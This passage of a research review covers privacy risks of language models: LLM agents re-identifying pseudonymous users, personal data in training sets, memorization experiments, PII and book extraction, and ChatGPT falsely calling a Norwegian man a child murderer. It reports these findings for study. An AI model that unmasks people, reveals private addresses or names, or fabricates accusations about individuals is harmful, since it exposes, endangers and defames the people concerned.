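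precision = πr / (πr + πw + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the base rate, the share of people who have a match, and r is recall. The rate of wrong matches is w among people who have a match and f among people who don't. When π is small, f matters most. In the bottom row, ten of every eleven matches are wrong. Most of the customers the insurer now suspects of having epilepsy may never have visited the forum, so the search mainly harms people who weren't in the data.

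A searcher can compensate by demanding stronger evidence before naming anyone. Lermen and colleagues estimated how well this works using Reddit accounts, each split into an earlier and a later part. They calculate that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, their method could find about 9% of the matches at 90% precision. But to reach that precision, the method must wrongly match only about one in a million of the accounts that have no match, and they measured this error rate on only about 5,000 such accounts. If the true rate were one in 10,000, precision would be about 8%, yet a test of that size would still show no errors about 60% of the time. They call their conclusion a conjecture, and their test is too small to confirm it for very rare matches.

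Lermen and colleagues also warn that the Hacker News profiles they tested were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. People who link to their LinkedIn page have usually not tried to hide, and their posts still mention employers, cities and interests after a model has removed the names. Recall would therefore probably be lower than 67% for people who take care to stay anonymous. Lermen and colleagues argue that the rate of wrong guesses should be similar in harder cases, because a well-calibrated searcher gives no answer when the evidence is weak. This is plausible, but they could not check it on people who had kept their identities secret, and for ethical reasons they did not try to unmask such users on Hacker News or Reddit.

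Once a searcher has a name, finding out more is cheap. *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese press report by 爱范儿, describes agents that compiled long dossiers on about 140 consenting volunteers for about $100 each.

### What the filters left in CommonPool

These experiments start from data without names, but cleaning a real training set may leave many names in. Hong and colleagues checked this for the public dataset CommonPool. In April 2025 they downloaded a random 0.1% of it, 12.8 million image-caption pairs, with the default face blurring on. They used software to search the captions, and any text visible in the images, for possible personal details. The software made many mistakes, so they looked at the flagged items themselves before counting them.

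They found credit cards with their security codes, driver's licences, passports and US social security numbers. They also found 168 résumés and cover letters that they could trace to real people. They matched each one to an online profile or news article that had the same name and agreed with the document on at least three details, such as a job title, a city or a graduation year. Scaled up to the whole dataset, this implies between 136,000 and 200,000 such documents. Some listed a disability, a criminal record or the birth dates of the applicant's children, and some gave referees' contact details.

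To check the blurring, Hong and colleagues ran a second face detector on 100,000 images. It found faces in 1,445 images where the curators' detector had found none, and the researchers confirmed that 854 of these showed real human faces. At that rate, the full dataset contains at least 100 million images with unblurred faces. Most of the faces are small, and a stranger might not recognize them, but 52 of the 854 images came with a name, and 48 showed young children.

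The sample also contained 142 images that linked someone's full name to their religion, race or sexual orientation. Of these, 139 showed a face. The default settings would have blurred the face in 119 but left the name and the sensitive detail. One caption gave the full name and medical condition of an unconscious child in a hospital bed. Many photo files also contained the coordinates of where the picture was taken, sometimes with a full name, and the download script saves this information for every image.

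Hong and colleagues regard their figures as minimums because their tools focused on English and missed many kinds of detail. CommonPool's curators, however, never promised anonymity. They warned that the dataset very probably contained sensitive material, and they intended it for academic research. Companies such as OpenAI describe more thorough cleaning, but developers often don't disclose their training data, so outsiders can't run the same audit on it. The results show how much automated cleaning can miss in billions of items, but not how well any particular company's filters work.

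Some newer evidence suggests that removing identifying details can protect people. *The Text Beside the Image* (Maier, 2026) reports a study in which Maier and colleagues combined as many as fifteen detectors of identifying details in clinical text. They measured what the detectors missed, how useful the text remained, and whether an attacker could still identify patients. Maier concludes that with enough detectors, pseudonymizing such text "has become very safe". Lermen and colleagues also cite earlier work in which even the best language models struggled to identify people in anonymized court decisions. However, hospitals and courts produce fairly regular documents and know roughly which details to look for.

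A forum post is harder to clean, because the details that identify Hanne are also what the post is about. If a developer removed the mentions of the bus, the ferry and the brother, little would remain that could help a model answer another driver with epilepsy. Narayanan and Shmatikov made the same point about Netflix, which could not have changed the ratings enough to protect people without spoiling the data for the contest.

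### From a dataset to a model's weights

In nearly all of these studies, the researchers already had the data. Li, and separately Lermen and colleagues, gave language models a text and had them search for its author. Someone who has only the finished model doesn't have Hanne's post to start from, and Hong and colleagues note that personal details in training data can't necessarily be extracted from a model. These experiments therefore show that removing names often fails to make a dataset anonymous, but they leave open whether training ends the connection. Re-identification would matter again if the model did reproduce Hanne's post, because a stranger could match the nameless text to the newspaper caption as easily as they could match the original.

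The models may also have memorized training data about some of the people they identified. Lermen and colleagues suspect that most developers train on Hacker News and Reddit, though probably not on LinkedIn profiles. Their method worked better when the models reasoned for longer, which suggests that memorization does not fully explain the results.

More recently, *Frontier models need only one text* (Iyyer, 2026) gave leading models a single text and asked who wrote it. The models had no web access and no list of candidates, so any knowledge of the author had to come from their weights. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right author for 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference. The reviews had never been public, so the model presumably recognized the authors from their other writing. Its success depended on how much of an author's writing had been in the training data.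 Training can therefore create a new way to identify people who publish a great deal, even in texts that the developer never had.

This doesn't mean that the model would reveal private facts about those authors unprompted, and we can't infer much from it about people who write little. Iyyer also tested Reddit comments, and the model gave the right username for 69% of them. But each of those writers had posted more than 500 times in the previous year, while Hanne has written one post and two replies.

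## Controlled training experiments: what a model keeps about a person

Iyyer had to assume that the models had trained on other writing by the reviewers the models named, because developers rarely publish their training data. Most tests of memorization have the same limitation. If a model correctly completes "Hanne Myrvik was born in ...", her birthplace may have been in its training data a thousand times or once, or the model may have guessed a Norwegian town because her name is Norwegian. Even when the training data is public, an observer can't easily tell whether a model reproduced a sentence because it appeared often or because it was simple, since the most frequent sentences may also be simpler than the rest.

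Researchers can get around this by writing biographies of people who don't exist. They decide at random how many copies of each to add to the training data, then train a model on the mixture. Nothing else in the data mentions these people, so the researchers know exactly what the model saw about each one and how often. They also leave some biographies out of the training data, and if the model does just as well on those, its results on the others come from guessing.

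### What counts as memorization

Studies that report different amounts of memorization often measure different things. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses three definitions. Verbatim memorization means the model reproduces a detail exactly when prompted with the words that came just before it in the training data. Associative memorization means the model produces the detail in response to a newly written prompt about the person, such as "The email of Hanne Myrvik is". Extractable memorization means the model produces the detail in response to a general request that mentions nobody, such as "Please list some phone numbers".

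Researchers usually test for verbatim memorization. They give the model the text of a training document up to the detail that interests them, then check whether its continuation matches the original. The simplest version always picks the most probable next word, which gives only one answer per prompt and can miss memorized text. Xiong and colleagues report that choosing at random among the probable words nearly doubled the leakage in one comparison, and that longer prompts also recover more. Some researchers also count near-copies, or give the model several possible answers and check which one it rates as most probable.

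These tests differ in how much they assume the person asking already knows. Anyone who can type in the hundred words before Hanne's diagnosis probably has her post already. Success on the verbatim test would prove that the weights contain the detail, but not that a stranger who knew only her name could get it. A model could also fail the verbatim test and still reveal the detail in answer to an ordinary question. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) cites evidence that verbatim memorization doesn't reliably predict what a model will reveal in answer to ordinary questions. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes whether a model has memorized a fact about someone from whether a particular version of the name retrieves it. For example, a model might connect epilepsy with "busmor" but produce nothing for "Hanne Myrvik".

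### The Hubble models

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained a set of models to study memorization. The eight main models cover every combination of two sizes (1 billion or 8 billion weights), two amounts of training text (100 billion or 500 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words), and two versions of that text, with and without planted documents. The project took about 200,000 hours of computing on high-end chips, which helps explain why nobody runs such experiments on models of commercial size.

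Each invented biography follows a template and gives a nationality, birthplace, birth date, university, occupation, email address and ID number. Wei and colleagues inserted each one 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times and removed ordinary documents that matched the planted text. The planted material also included court records, book passages, chats and test questions, but in total it made up less than 0.1% of even the smaller training set.

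They then tried to recover the details with prompts that gave varying amounts of information. To find the university of an invented woman called Dora Sloan, the fuller prompts first stated her nationality and birthplace, while the shortest gave only her name. For people whose biographies appeared 16 times, attacks on the 8-billion-weight model trained on 100 billion tokens were close to 100% accurate when the prompt supplied most of the other facts, but much less accurate when it gave only a name. Recovery was easiest when the model could pick the answer from a short list, usually of ten, and harder when it had to write the answer unaided.

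The control group shows why that comparison is needed, because even models that had never seen the biographies could often produce the right nationality from the name alone. Among details that nobody could guess, a model can reveal one from a document and not another. Email addresses came out with every kind of prompt. The ID number, a long random string, came out when the prompt contained the rest of the biography, but when it contained only the name, the model wrote a generic sentence instead.

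Sixteen copies is a lot for a private person's life story. Membership inference gives a better idea of what happens with fewer. Wei and colleagues planted some biographies in the training data and left others out. The table shows how often the best of four tests rated a planted biography as more likely to have been in the training data than one left out. Guessing would score 50%. Both models trained on 500 billion tokens.

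| Copies in the training data | 1 billion weights | 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 57% |
| 4 | 57% | 69% |
| 16 | 72% | 90% |
| 64 | 95% | 100% |

A single copy is barely detectable, which agrees with Du and colleagues' findings on pre-training data. The larger model's scores are higher at every step, and Wei and colleagues found the same effect of size in their other tests.

### Dilution and order

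More training text has the opposite effect. When Wei and colleagues trained the 8-billion-weight model on 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, with the same planted documents, the model needed more copies of a document to reach the same level of memorization on nearly every task. They conclude that memorization depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the whole training set. A password that appears once is therefore at greater risk of being memorized in a small training set than in a large one.

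Wei and colleagues mention Llama 3, a commercial model trained on 15 trillion tokens, 150 times as many as their smaller training set. If only the ratio of copies to total tokens mattered, 16 copies in their experiment would correspond to 2,400 copies in Llama 3's data. But developers usually make models larger when they add training data, and larger models memorize from fewer copies. Hubble can't show which effect is stronger at the scale of today's leading systems.

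This may also explain an apparent conflict with the poisoning experiments by Souly and colleagues, in which a roughly constant number of planted documents was enough to poison a model regardless of the amount of ordinary text. Souly and colleagues enlarged the model along with the training set, so the larger model may have made up for the dilution. Wei and colleagues kept the model the same size and changed only the amount of text.

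The order of the data also matters. Wei and colleagues trained more 1-billion-weight models in which the planted documents appeared during only part of the training. When all the copies came in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorized them. When they came in the last quarter, it had memorized more than a model trained on the same documents spread over the whole run. Memorization rose while the copies were appearing, peaked after the last one, and then faded. A likely reason, described by Xiong and colleagues, is that training on later material keeps changing the same weights and gradually overwrites the effects of earlier material.

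Wei and colleagues therefore recommend putting sensitive data early in training. That could help with a whole category of material, such as an archive of court records. It is less useful for a post like Hanne's, because a developer who could use software to identify the post as sensitive could leave it out of training.

### Reworded biographies and chats under a username

Identical copies don't closely match how most people appear online. A person in the news, for example, appears in dozens of articles that give the same facts in different words. Wei and colleagues therefore trained two more models on data in which another language model had reworded every copy of each biography, keeping all the facts. When the prompt supplied everything else about the person, the 8-billion-weight model chose the missing fact correctly 89% of the time, down from 100% with exact copies. But when the prompt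 gave only a name, the model trained on reworded biographies did better than the one trained on exact copies, at least for people who appeared many times.

A likely explanation is that exact copies teach the model a string of words that it can continue only from the right starting point, while varied descriptions teach it to connect the facts with the person. Varied descriptions therefore put the person at more risk, because a stranger can get the facts from the model without having the original text. The result depended on the model's size and the kind of test. For example, the 1-billion-weight model could not write out the facts after training on reworded biographies.

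Another part of the experiment resembles Hanne's situation on the forum. Wei and colleagues planted conversations in which one speaker had a random username and talked in keeping with a short character description, such as a dancer who dislikes country music. The descriptions themselves were not in the training data. When the researchers gave the model a username and asked it to choose the right description from ten, it did about as well as chance. They then gave it a description and asked it to choose the right username from ten. The best result came from the 8-billion-weight model on conversations that appeared 64 times in the training data. It chose correctly 34% of the time, against 10% for guessing.

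The model can therefore connect a username with traits the person revealed only in conversation, but weakly, and only after many repetitions. The same information was almost inaccessible from one direction and partly accessible from the other. Wei and colleagues note that all their tests give lower limits, because a better prompt might recover more.

### When the prompt gives the answer away

Luo and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion from real data. They studied three multilingual models with between 560 million and 13 billion weights, all trained on a public collection of web text. They gathered passages from that collection, in 32 languages, that contained a name, an email address and a phone number. They then prompted the models with the hundred tokens before each address or number and checked the continuation. The largest model completed 1.08% of the email addresses and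 0.23% of the phone numbers correctly.

They then asked how many of these successes were really memorization. To measure how much of an email address the prompt already contains, they ignore capitals, punctuation and endings such as ".no", and split the address at the @ sign. For each part they find the longest unbroken run of characters that also appears in the prompt. In simplified form, the measure is:

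overlap = (longest shared run, first part + longest shared run, second part) / (characters in both parts)

Suppose Hanne's address is hanne.myrvik@fjordbuss.no. Its two parts, "hannemyrvik" and "fjordbuss", have 11 and 9 characters. The prompt "Hanne Myrvik, email:" contains all of the first part but only one letter of the second, "r", so the overlap is (11 + 1) / 20, or 0.60. The overlap rises to 1 if the prompt also names her employer, and it would be much lower if her address were unrelated to her name.

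| Prompt | Address | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Hanne Myrvik, email: | busmor77@fjordbuss.no | 2/17 = 0.12 |
| Hanne Myrvik, email: | hanne.myrvik@fjordbuss.no | 12/20 = 0.60 |
| Hanne Myrvik, Fjordbuss, email: | hanne.myrvik@fjordbuss.no | 20/20 = 1.00 |

The average overlap was 0.90 for the addresses that the largest model completed correctly and 0.50 for the others. When Luo and colleagues counted only the cases with an overlap below 0.5, the success rate fell to nearly zero in every language. The phone numbers followed the same pattern. In many of the successful cases, the prompt contained a fax number or an extension that differed from the right answer by a digit or two.

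Their best evidence comes from a test on 16,826 passages that were not in the training data. The models' success rose with the overlap in almost exactly the same way as on training passages. A model that completes unseen addresses about as often as seen ones is mostly following naming conventions. When prompts gave only a person's name, or a name and one other contact detail, the models recovered even less, about 0.06% of the email addresses. Most of these were Gmail addresses built from the name.

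The results of the general requests are harder to dismiss. Luo and colleagues call the leakage negligible because only about 0.3% of the largest model's output was genuine, and much of that consisted of generic addresses such as those starting with "info@". But they generated 20,000 answers in each language for each kind of detail, so even that small share included 140 real email addresses and 2,074 real phone numbers. Whether that is negligible depends on how many of the phone numbers belong to private individuals, which is not clear from the totals.

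### How far the reassuring result carries

Luo and colleagues tested older model designs, and even their largest model is small by current standards. They checked only the most probable continuation, except for the general requests, and did not study fine-tuning. They also didn't sort the addresses by how often each appeared. If most appeared only a few times, Hubble's results would suggest very little memorization, and the two studies would be consistent.

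Counting only low-overlap cases leaves out many of the addresses that strangers would most like to find, because many people's addresses contain their names. A high overlap shows that the model could have guessed the address, but it doesn't prove that it did. In the example with an overlap of 0.60, the prompt reveals "hanne.myrvik" but not which of many possible companies comes after the @ sign.

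The measure would work badly for a diagnosis, because it compares letters and ignores meaning. Almost any model could guess "epilepsy" from the prompt "Hanne had two seizures and can't drive for a year", but the prompt shares few letters with that word, so the filter would count the guess as memorization. For illnesses, a comparison with models that weren't trained on the text is much more informative.

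Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) found much higher rates in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*. They hand-checked 483 email addresses, phone numbers and internet addresses from the Pile, a public training set. Given up to 80 tokens of preceding text, a model with 6.9 billion weights completed 13.6% of them exactly, including almost 20% of the email addresses. A model with 160 million weights completed 2.7%. But they did not check whether the prompts hinted at the answers, so some of these completions may have been guesses too.

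*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) argues that any claim of memorization needs a matched comparison with similar text that the model never saw. Luo and colleagues include such a comparison, but Subramani and colleagues don't. The paper also warns that failing to recover something with one method doesn't show that every other method would fail. Luo and colleagues' results give good reason to distrust high leakage rates for email addresses that follow a pattern, but they don't show that models never memorize personal details. Hubble's planted biographies demonstrate that models do memorize such details.

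### Real addresses from a blank email

Researchers can also use real personal data as a natural experiment if they know what was in the training set. One such set, the Pile, contains emails from Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) compiled a list of 86,689 email addresses from those emails. They then tested GPT-J, an openly available model with 6 billion weights that was trained on the Pile. They prompted it 5,000 times with an email header whose fields, such as "From:", "To:" and "Subject:", were left blank.

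Over three such runs, GPT-J's answers contained an average of 374 different addresses from the list. The prompts included no names or text from real emails. When Makhlouf and colleagues instead used the opening words of real training emails, they recovered 413 addresses. A blank header probably works so well because it looks like the start of the emails in the training data.

The 374 genuine addresses were only 7.5% of the address-like strings that GPT-J wrote. The rest were not on the list and may have been invented. A smaller model, given a different set of prompts, wrote an average of 1,632 address-like strings, of which only 27 were on the list. An earlier team had used the same model and prompts and reported 245 email addresses without checking them against the training data. Counting every plausible string as a leak can therefore overstate the problem many times over. Checking only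 against Enron's emails understates it, because this misses any real address that came from elsewhere in the Pile.

Verifying an address doesn't show how the model produced it. Many Enron addresses follow the pattern first.last@enron.com, so a model that had learned the pattern could combine it with a common name and produce a real address by chance. Luo and colleagues also tested GPT-J on Enron emails, prompting it with the text before each address. The prompts for the 333 addresses it completed revealed more of the answer than the other prompts did.

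Repetition in the training data helps to separate the two explanations. Makhlouf and colleagues sorted the addresses by how often each appears in that data, and counted those that appeared in the output of any of their 63 runs on seven models.

| Appearances in the training data | Addresses on the list | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,806 | 0.2% |
| 2–3 | 23,173 | 0.3% |
| 4–5 | 15,864 | 0.3% |
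| 6–13 | 28,192 | 0.7% |
| 14–49 | 13,232 | 2.5% |
| 50 or more | 4,422 | 26.9% |

A lucky guess should be about as likely for an address that appears once as for one that appears fifty times, unless people with common names also write more emails. Guessing can't easily explain the steep rise at the bottom of the table. The models probably produced most of the often-repeated addresses because they had trained on them so many times. The few recoveries at the top could easily be guesses.

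Model size had a strong effect here too. In one family of models that differed only in size, the smaller model produced 6 genuine addresses from blank headers, and one with nine times as many weights produced 263.

A person gets the same unwanted mail whether the model memorized their address or guessed it, but the difference matters when deciding whether their data is still connected to the model. The model would have produced a guessed address even if the developer had never used that person's emails, so removing those emails would not help.

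### Who is most exposed

People whose details appear many times are at the greatest risk, and they may not be famous. An Enron employee's address could appear hundreds of times because every reply copied the signature containing it. Developers can reduce this repetition by deleting duplicates, as OpenAI says it does. Xiong and colleagues cite an experiment in which models trained on data with duplicates produced ten times as much memorized text as models trained on data without them.

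Deleting duplicates protects a person much less when many pages describe them in different words. Each article about a local politician, a crime victim or the subject of a viral story is a separate document, and the reworded biographies in Hubble suggest that this variety makes it easier to get the facts from the model using only the person's name. The false story about Hanne would therefore be more dangerous to her if the websites rewrote it instead of copying it.

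People whose data comes late in training are also more exposed, though they have no practical way to find out when it was used. Fine-tuning data comes last, so this applies to the letter that Hanne approved with a thumbs-up. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that how often a personal detail appeared in the fine-tuning data did little to predict whether a model memorized it. Details in document headers were among the most frequent, yet the models memorized them only when each training step changed the weights about ten times as much. The documents were artificial, so real letters might give different results.

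Hanne's forum post appears in the data twice, including a copy on another site, and most of it went into pre-training along with billions of other documents. In Hubble, the tests could barely detect any trace of a biography with so few copies. Feldman's theory suggests that her post could still improve the model's answers to people in similar circumstances, even if no one could recover her words. A much larger model might retain more of the post, but no controlled experiment has yet planted a biography in a model of that size.

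## Studies of deployed models: what they reveal and assert about people

Commercial models are much larger than the ones in controlled experiments, and outsiders rarely know what text the models were trained on. Researchers can only question the finished model and infer from its answers what it learned. This works well for long passages but much less well for single facts about a person.

### From GPT-2 to whole novels

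The first well-known extraction study targeted GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019. As Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025) recount in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction from Large Language Models*, Carlini and colleagues (2021) had GPT-2 generate a large amount of text, then used membership inference to pick out the passages most likely to come from its training data. Some of these passages contained sensitive information. Nasr and colleagues (2023) extracted gigabytes of training data from several models and also recovered passages from ChatGPT. They couldn't see ChatGPT's training data, so they counted a passage only if at least 50 tokens in a row appeared verbatim in a large collection of web text. The longest was just over 4,000 characters.

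In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered far longer passages. In August and September 2025 they tested four commercial models, all of which now have successors. They gave each model the first sentence or two of a book, then repeatedly asked it to continue without supplying more of the text. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words that came in the right order. The table shows their results for the first Harry Potter novel.

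| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 4.0% | 821 words |

Ahmed and colleagues warn against reading these figures as a ranking, because each comes from a single run and they chose different settings for each model to extract as much text as possible. The companies' safeguards reduced extraction without preventing it. GPT-4.1, for example, refused to continue after the first chapter, but that doesn't show it hadn't memorized the rest.

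The researchers tried to extract text from thirteen books, and most attempts recovered no more than 10% of the text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced over 94% of four books, including *1984* and two that are out of copyright. As a check, the researchers also tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and none of the models could continue it.

These results are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that its models keep no copies of their training data. Even the 4% from GPT-4.1 is about 3,200 words, or most of a chapter.

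### Why a private person's record is different

Famous books are among the easiest texts to extract. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that an openly available model had memorized heavily, according to an earlier study. These books are in several commonly used training collections, and people quote them all over the web. In the Hubble experiments, a text with many copies was far easier to recover than one with a single copy. None of the four models got past the opening of *The Duchess War*, a less famous romance novel among the thirteen books. Hanne's forum post, with its two copies, is much more obscure than any published novel.

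Unlike the first sentence of *Harry Potter*, which anyone can look up, the beginning of Hanne's post is known only to people who have seen it. If the model did produce something about her, a stranger would have nothing to check it against. A one-word diagnosis might also be a guess, whereas a hundred words that match a novel can't be a coincidence.

In tests by Ahmed and colleagues, GPT-4.1 reproduced no passage of *A Game of Thrones* long enough for them to count, but the text it generated used the book's characters and retold some of its events. They did not measure how often this happened. A model might similarly fail to reproduce a post's wording but still repeat its claims about someone, so researchers also have to ask the model about that person.

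### Asking models about people by name

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) acknowledges that OpenAI's models may have information about people with a significant presence on the public internet, such as celebrities. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) presents a way to measure which facts a model associates with a particular person. The method must account for what a model can predict from the name alone, as the models in the Hubble control group did with nationalities.

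Staufer's method puts a fact into a sentence, such as "Hanne Myrvik was born in Bergen", and measures how surprising the model finds the last word. Surprise here is a number calculated from the word's probability, and it is lower for words the model considers likely. The method then makes two corrections. It compares the result with the same sentence about "this person", and it repeats that comparison for made-up names that look like the real one. In simplified form:

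score = (surprise for "this person" − surprise for the name) − average of (surprise for "this person" − surprise for a lookalike name)

Suppose the surprise for "Bergen" is 9 with "this person", 5 with Hanne's name and 5.5 on average with the lookalike names. Her score is (9 − 5) − (9 − 5.5), or 0.5. Her name made "Bergen" much more likely, but similar names raised its likelihood almost as much, so the model probably contains little information about her in particular. The method calculates a score for the true answer and for 100 false ones, and a fact counts as memorized only if the true answer scores highest.

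Staufer tested 15 openly available models on the occupation, language, birthplace, gender and citizenship of 200 people from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. Half were well known and half were not, judging by measures such as how many people read their Wikipedia pages. When scoring required consistent results across eleven wordings, a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights scored 38.8% for the well-known people and 22.4% for the lesser-known ones. When one successful wording was enough, the score for the well-known group rose above 80%. Training a model to follow instructions raised the scores for every fact except gender.

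Even the lesser-known people in this study are public enough to have a Wikidata entry, unlike Hanne. In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) adapted the method to commercial models and tried it on ordinary people. They tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 50 features of each of 303 EU residents. The model was right at least 60% of the time for 11 of the features, including gender, hair color, eye color, languages spoken and sexual orientation.

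Most of these features are easy to guess. A first name usually indicates gender, a surname suggests a country, and the country suggests a language and a likely hair color. A model that called everyone heterosexual would be right far more than 60% of the time. Staufer and Morehouse point out that the model also did well on less common traits, such as blue eyes, when brown is the most common worldwide. But blue eyes are common in northern Europe, so the model could guess them from a Scandinavian name. They caution that an answer may reflect inference rather than knowledge of the person. The result shows that a chatbot will describe ordinary people with some accuracy, but it isn't good evidence that their data was in the training set.

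For public figures, there is evidence that models reveal details that couldn't be guessed from a name. In *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout*, Ha, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.2 about 28 public figures, including politicians, actors, technology executives and federal judges, and told it not to search the internet. It gave a precise birthday for all 28, a consistent email address for 58% and a consistent home address for 54%. A model can consistently give a wrong address, so the last two figures may overstate how often it was right. A celebrity's birthday is usually on Wikipedia already, but revealing a judge's home address is serious because judges have increasingly received death threats.

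None of the 28 was an ordinary person, and these figures are no evidence that Llama 3.2 could give Hanne's address. But many people fall somewhere between public figures and ordinary people. Ha and colleagues mention an adult film performer, well known under her stage name, who was exposed to harassment after xAI's Grok chatbot revealed her private legal name and birth date.

### Asking in another language

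A stranger might ask a model in English about someone who wrote in Norwegian. Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, tested whether a change of language keeps models from revealing memorized personal information. They took English web pages that contained an email address, a phone number or a Twitter handle, and prompted seven open models with the 200 tokens before that detail, both in the original English and in machine translation. They searched the web for a sample of the translations and found no matches, so the translations were probably not in the models' training data.

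The table gives the number of details that two of the models completed correctly.

| Detail (number tested) | GPT-J, English | GPT-J, French | Llama 3.2 3B, English | Llama 3.2 3B, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter handles (9,005) | 1,020 | 426 | 548 | 492 |
| Email addresses (4,695) | 726 | 121 | 329 | 195 |
| Phone numbers (3,000) | 495 | 18 | 388 | 111 |

GPT-J was trained mostly on English, and Llama 3.2 on many languages. Llama recovered fewer details than GPT-J in English but retained many more of them in French. Nazare and colleagues conclude that multilingual training links the same content across languages, so a safeguard tested only in English may fail to protect people in others.

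Luo and colleagues' objection about email addresses also applies here. A translator would normally leave names and handles unchanged, so a model could copy or guess the answer just as well from the French version. Nazare and colleagues' method does not account for this, and handles, the easiest details to copy from earlier in the page, survived translation best. Rewording the English text cut the number of handles and email addresses to roughly a quarter or a third. This suggests that the models depended on the exact wording they had memorized, but rewording may also have removed some of the clues.

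The study doesn't separate public figures from private individuals. The pages include blogs, forums and news sites, so the details are probably about both. The researchers supplied a page's text, not just a name, so the figures don't measure what a stranger could learn about a particular person.

### Proving that a text was in the data

Hanne may first want to know whether a developer used her post. Membership inference is a way to test this, based on the fact that training makes a model slightly better at predicting the texts it trained on. The simplest tests measure how well the model predicts the post. But some texts are easy for any model to predict, so stronger tests involve training many comparison models, some with the post and some without it, and checking which group the model resembles.

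Early reports of success at detecting training data were often misleading. Researchers typically used older texts as examples of training data and newer ones as examples of text outside it. According to Al Sahili and colleagues, Meeus and colleagues showed that a simple program could tell such groups apart almost perfectly from the words alone, without using the model. When Duan and colleagues took both groups from the same collection, the tests often did little better than guessing. Critics objected that the similarity between the groups made the task harder than usual. But Hanne's case is hard for the same reason, because a post that a scraper missed would look much like one it copied.

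Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, applied one of the strongest tests for whether a text was in a model's training data to models with up to 1 billion weights. They measured how often the test ranked a text from the training data above one from outside it, where guessing would score 0.5. The test did better than guessing, but scored below 0.7 in practical settings.

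Suppose a test reaches 0.7 by flagging 70% of the texts that were in the data and 30% of those that weren't. If 1,000 people whose posts weren't used try it, 300 will wrongly conclude that their posts were. Hanne couldn't run such a test herself, because it requires training many models similar to the one she is asking about.

"Membership inference attacks cannot prove that a model was trained on your data" (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) states its main claim in its title. It is cited in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025). To treat a positive result as proof, Hanne would need to know how often the test wrongly flags posts like hers. Measuring that requires very similar posts that were definitely not in the training data, and nobody can be sure of having such a set for ordinary writing.

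Some texts offer a way around this. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) uses identifiers, such as long random codes, that already appear in text. Researchers can create new codes of the same type, which can't have been in the data, and see whether the model predicts the original ones better. The Pile contains more than 30,000 types of such identifiers. This may help a large website show that a developer used its pages, but it wouldn't help Hanne, whose post contains no such code.

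Most people therefore can't prove that they were in a model's training data, unless the data is public or the developer tells them. Extraction can provide proof, but only for the few whose text the model reproduces at length. A negative result doesn't prove that a person's data wasn't used. Hayes and colleagues also found that how easily a test detects a text doesn't reliably indicate how easily someone could extract it. A rule that protected only people who could prove a developer had used their data would leave out nearly everyone.

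### A murder that never happened

Arve Hjalmar Holmen is a Norwegian man who has never been a public figure. According to a complaint the privacy organization noyb (2025) filed for him with Norway's data protection authority, he asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, tried to kill the third, and received a 21-year prison sentence. It added that someone had found the boys in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020, and that the case had shocked the nation.

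Nobody has ever accused Holmen of a crime. But he does come from Trondheim and have three sons, and the age gap between them in ChatGPT's story was close to the real one. Holmen told the BBC, in *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, that he was most scared that someone could read the answer and believe it. The true details would make it more convincing to anyone who knew him.

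The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that it was unclear where the true details came from or why ChatGPT invented the murders. The training data may have included something about the family, or the model may have guessed, since Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities. Guessing three sons and a similar age gap would be quite a coincidence, but a very large number of people use ChatGPT, and many have presumably asked about themselves. ChatGPT would get several details right by luck for a few of them, and the news covers those cases.

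As far as anyone knows, no text in the training data said that Holmen had killed anyone. The model produces likely words, and when a user asks who someone is, the likely answer describes a person known for something. Private citizens in news reports are often known for a crime or a tragedy. This explanation is only plausible, but if it is right, a model can harm someone without having learned anything about them.

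Deleting a person's data may not stop a model from inventing facts about them. Staufer notes that models may invent details when they have little to identify someone by. People who rarely appear online may therefore be the easiest to invent facts about, even though real facts about them are the hardest to extract. If a developer removed every mention of Holmen from the training data, the model would have even less information to contradict the false story about him.

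OpenAI told the BBC that the case concerned an earlier version of ChatGPT. An agency report in Dawn (2025) says ChatGPT now searches the web and no longer calls Holmen a murderer. It also cites noyb's claim that the false information is still in the system. Web search can change the answer without changing the weights, so the model might still produce a similar story with search turned off. But the model may have put the story together while answering, with no stored false record to delete, which would make it hard to say what a right to correction should apply to.

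### Harms that don't depend on the training data

Most research on AI privacy doesn't deal with cases like Holmen's. Mireshghallah and Li reviewed 1,322 AI privacy papers from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025, and argue that researchers have concentrated far too much on memorization. They sort privacy incidents into five kinds and count the papers relevant to each. The table's last column adds whether someone who was never in the training data could be the victim.

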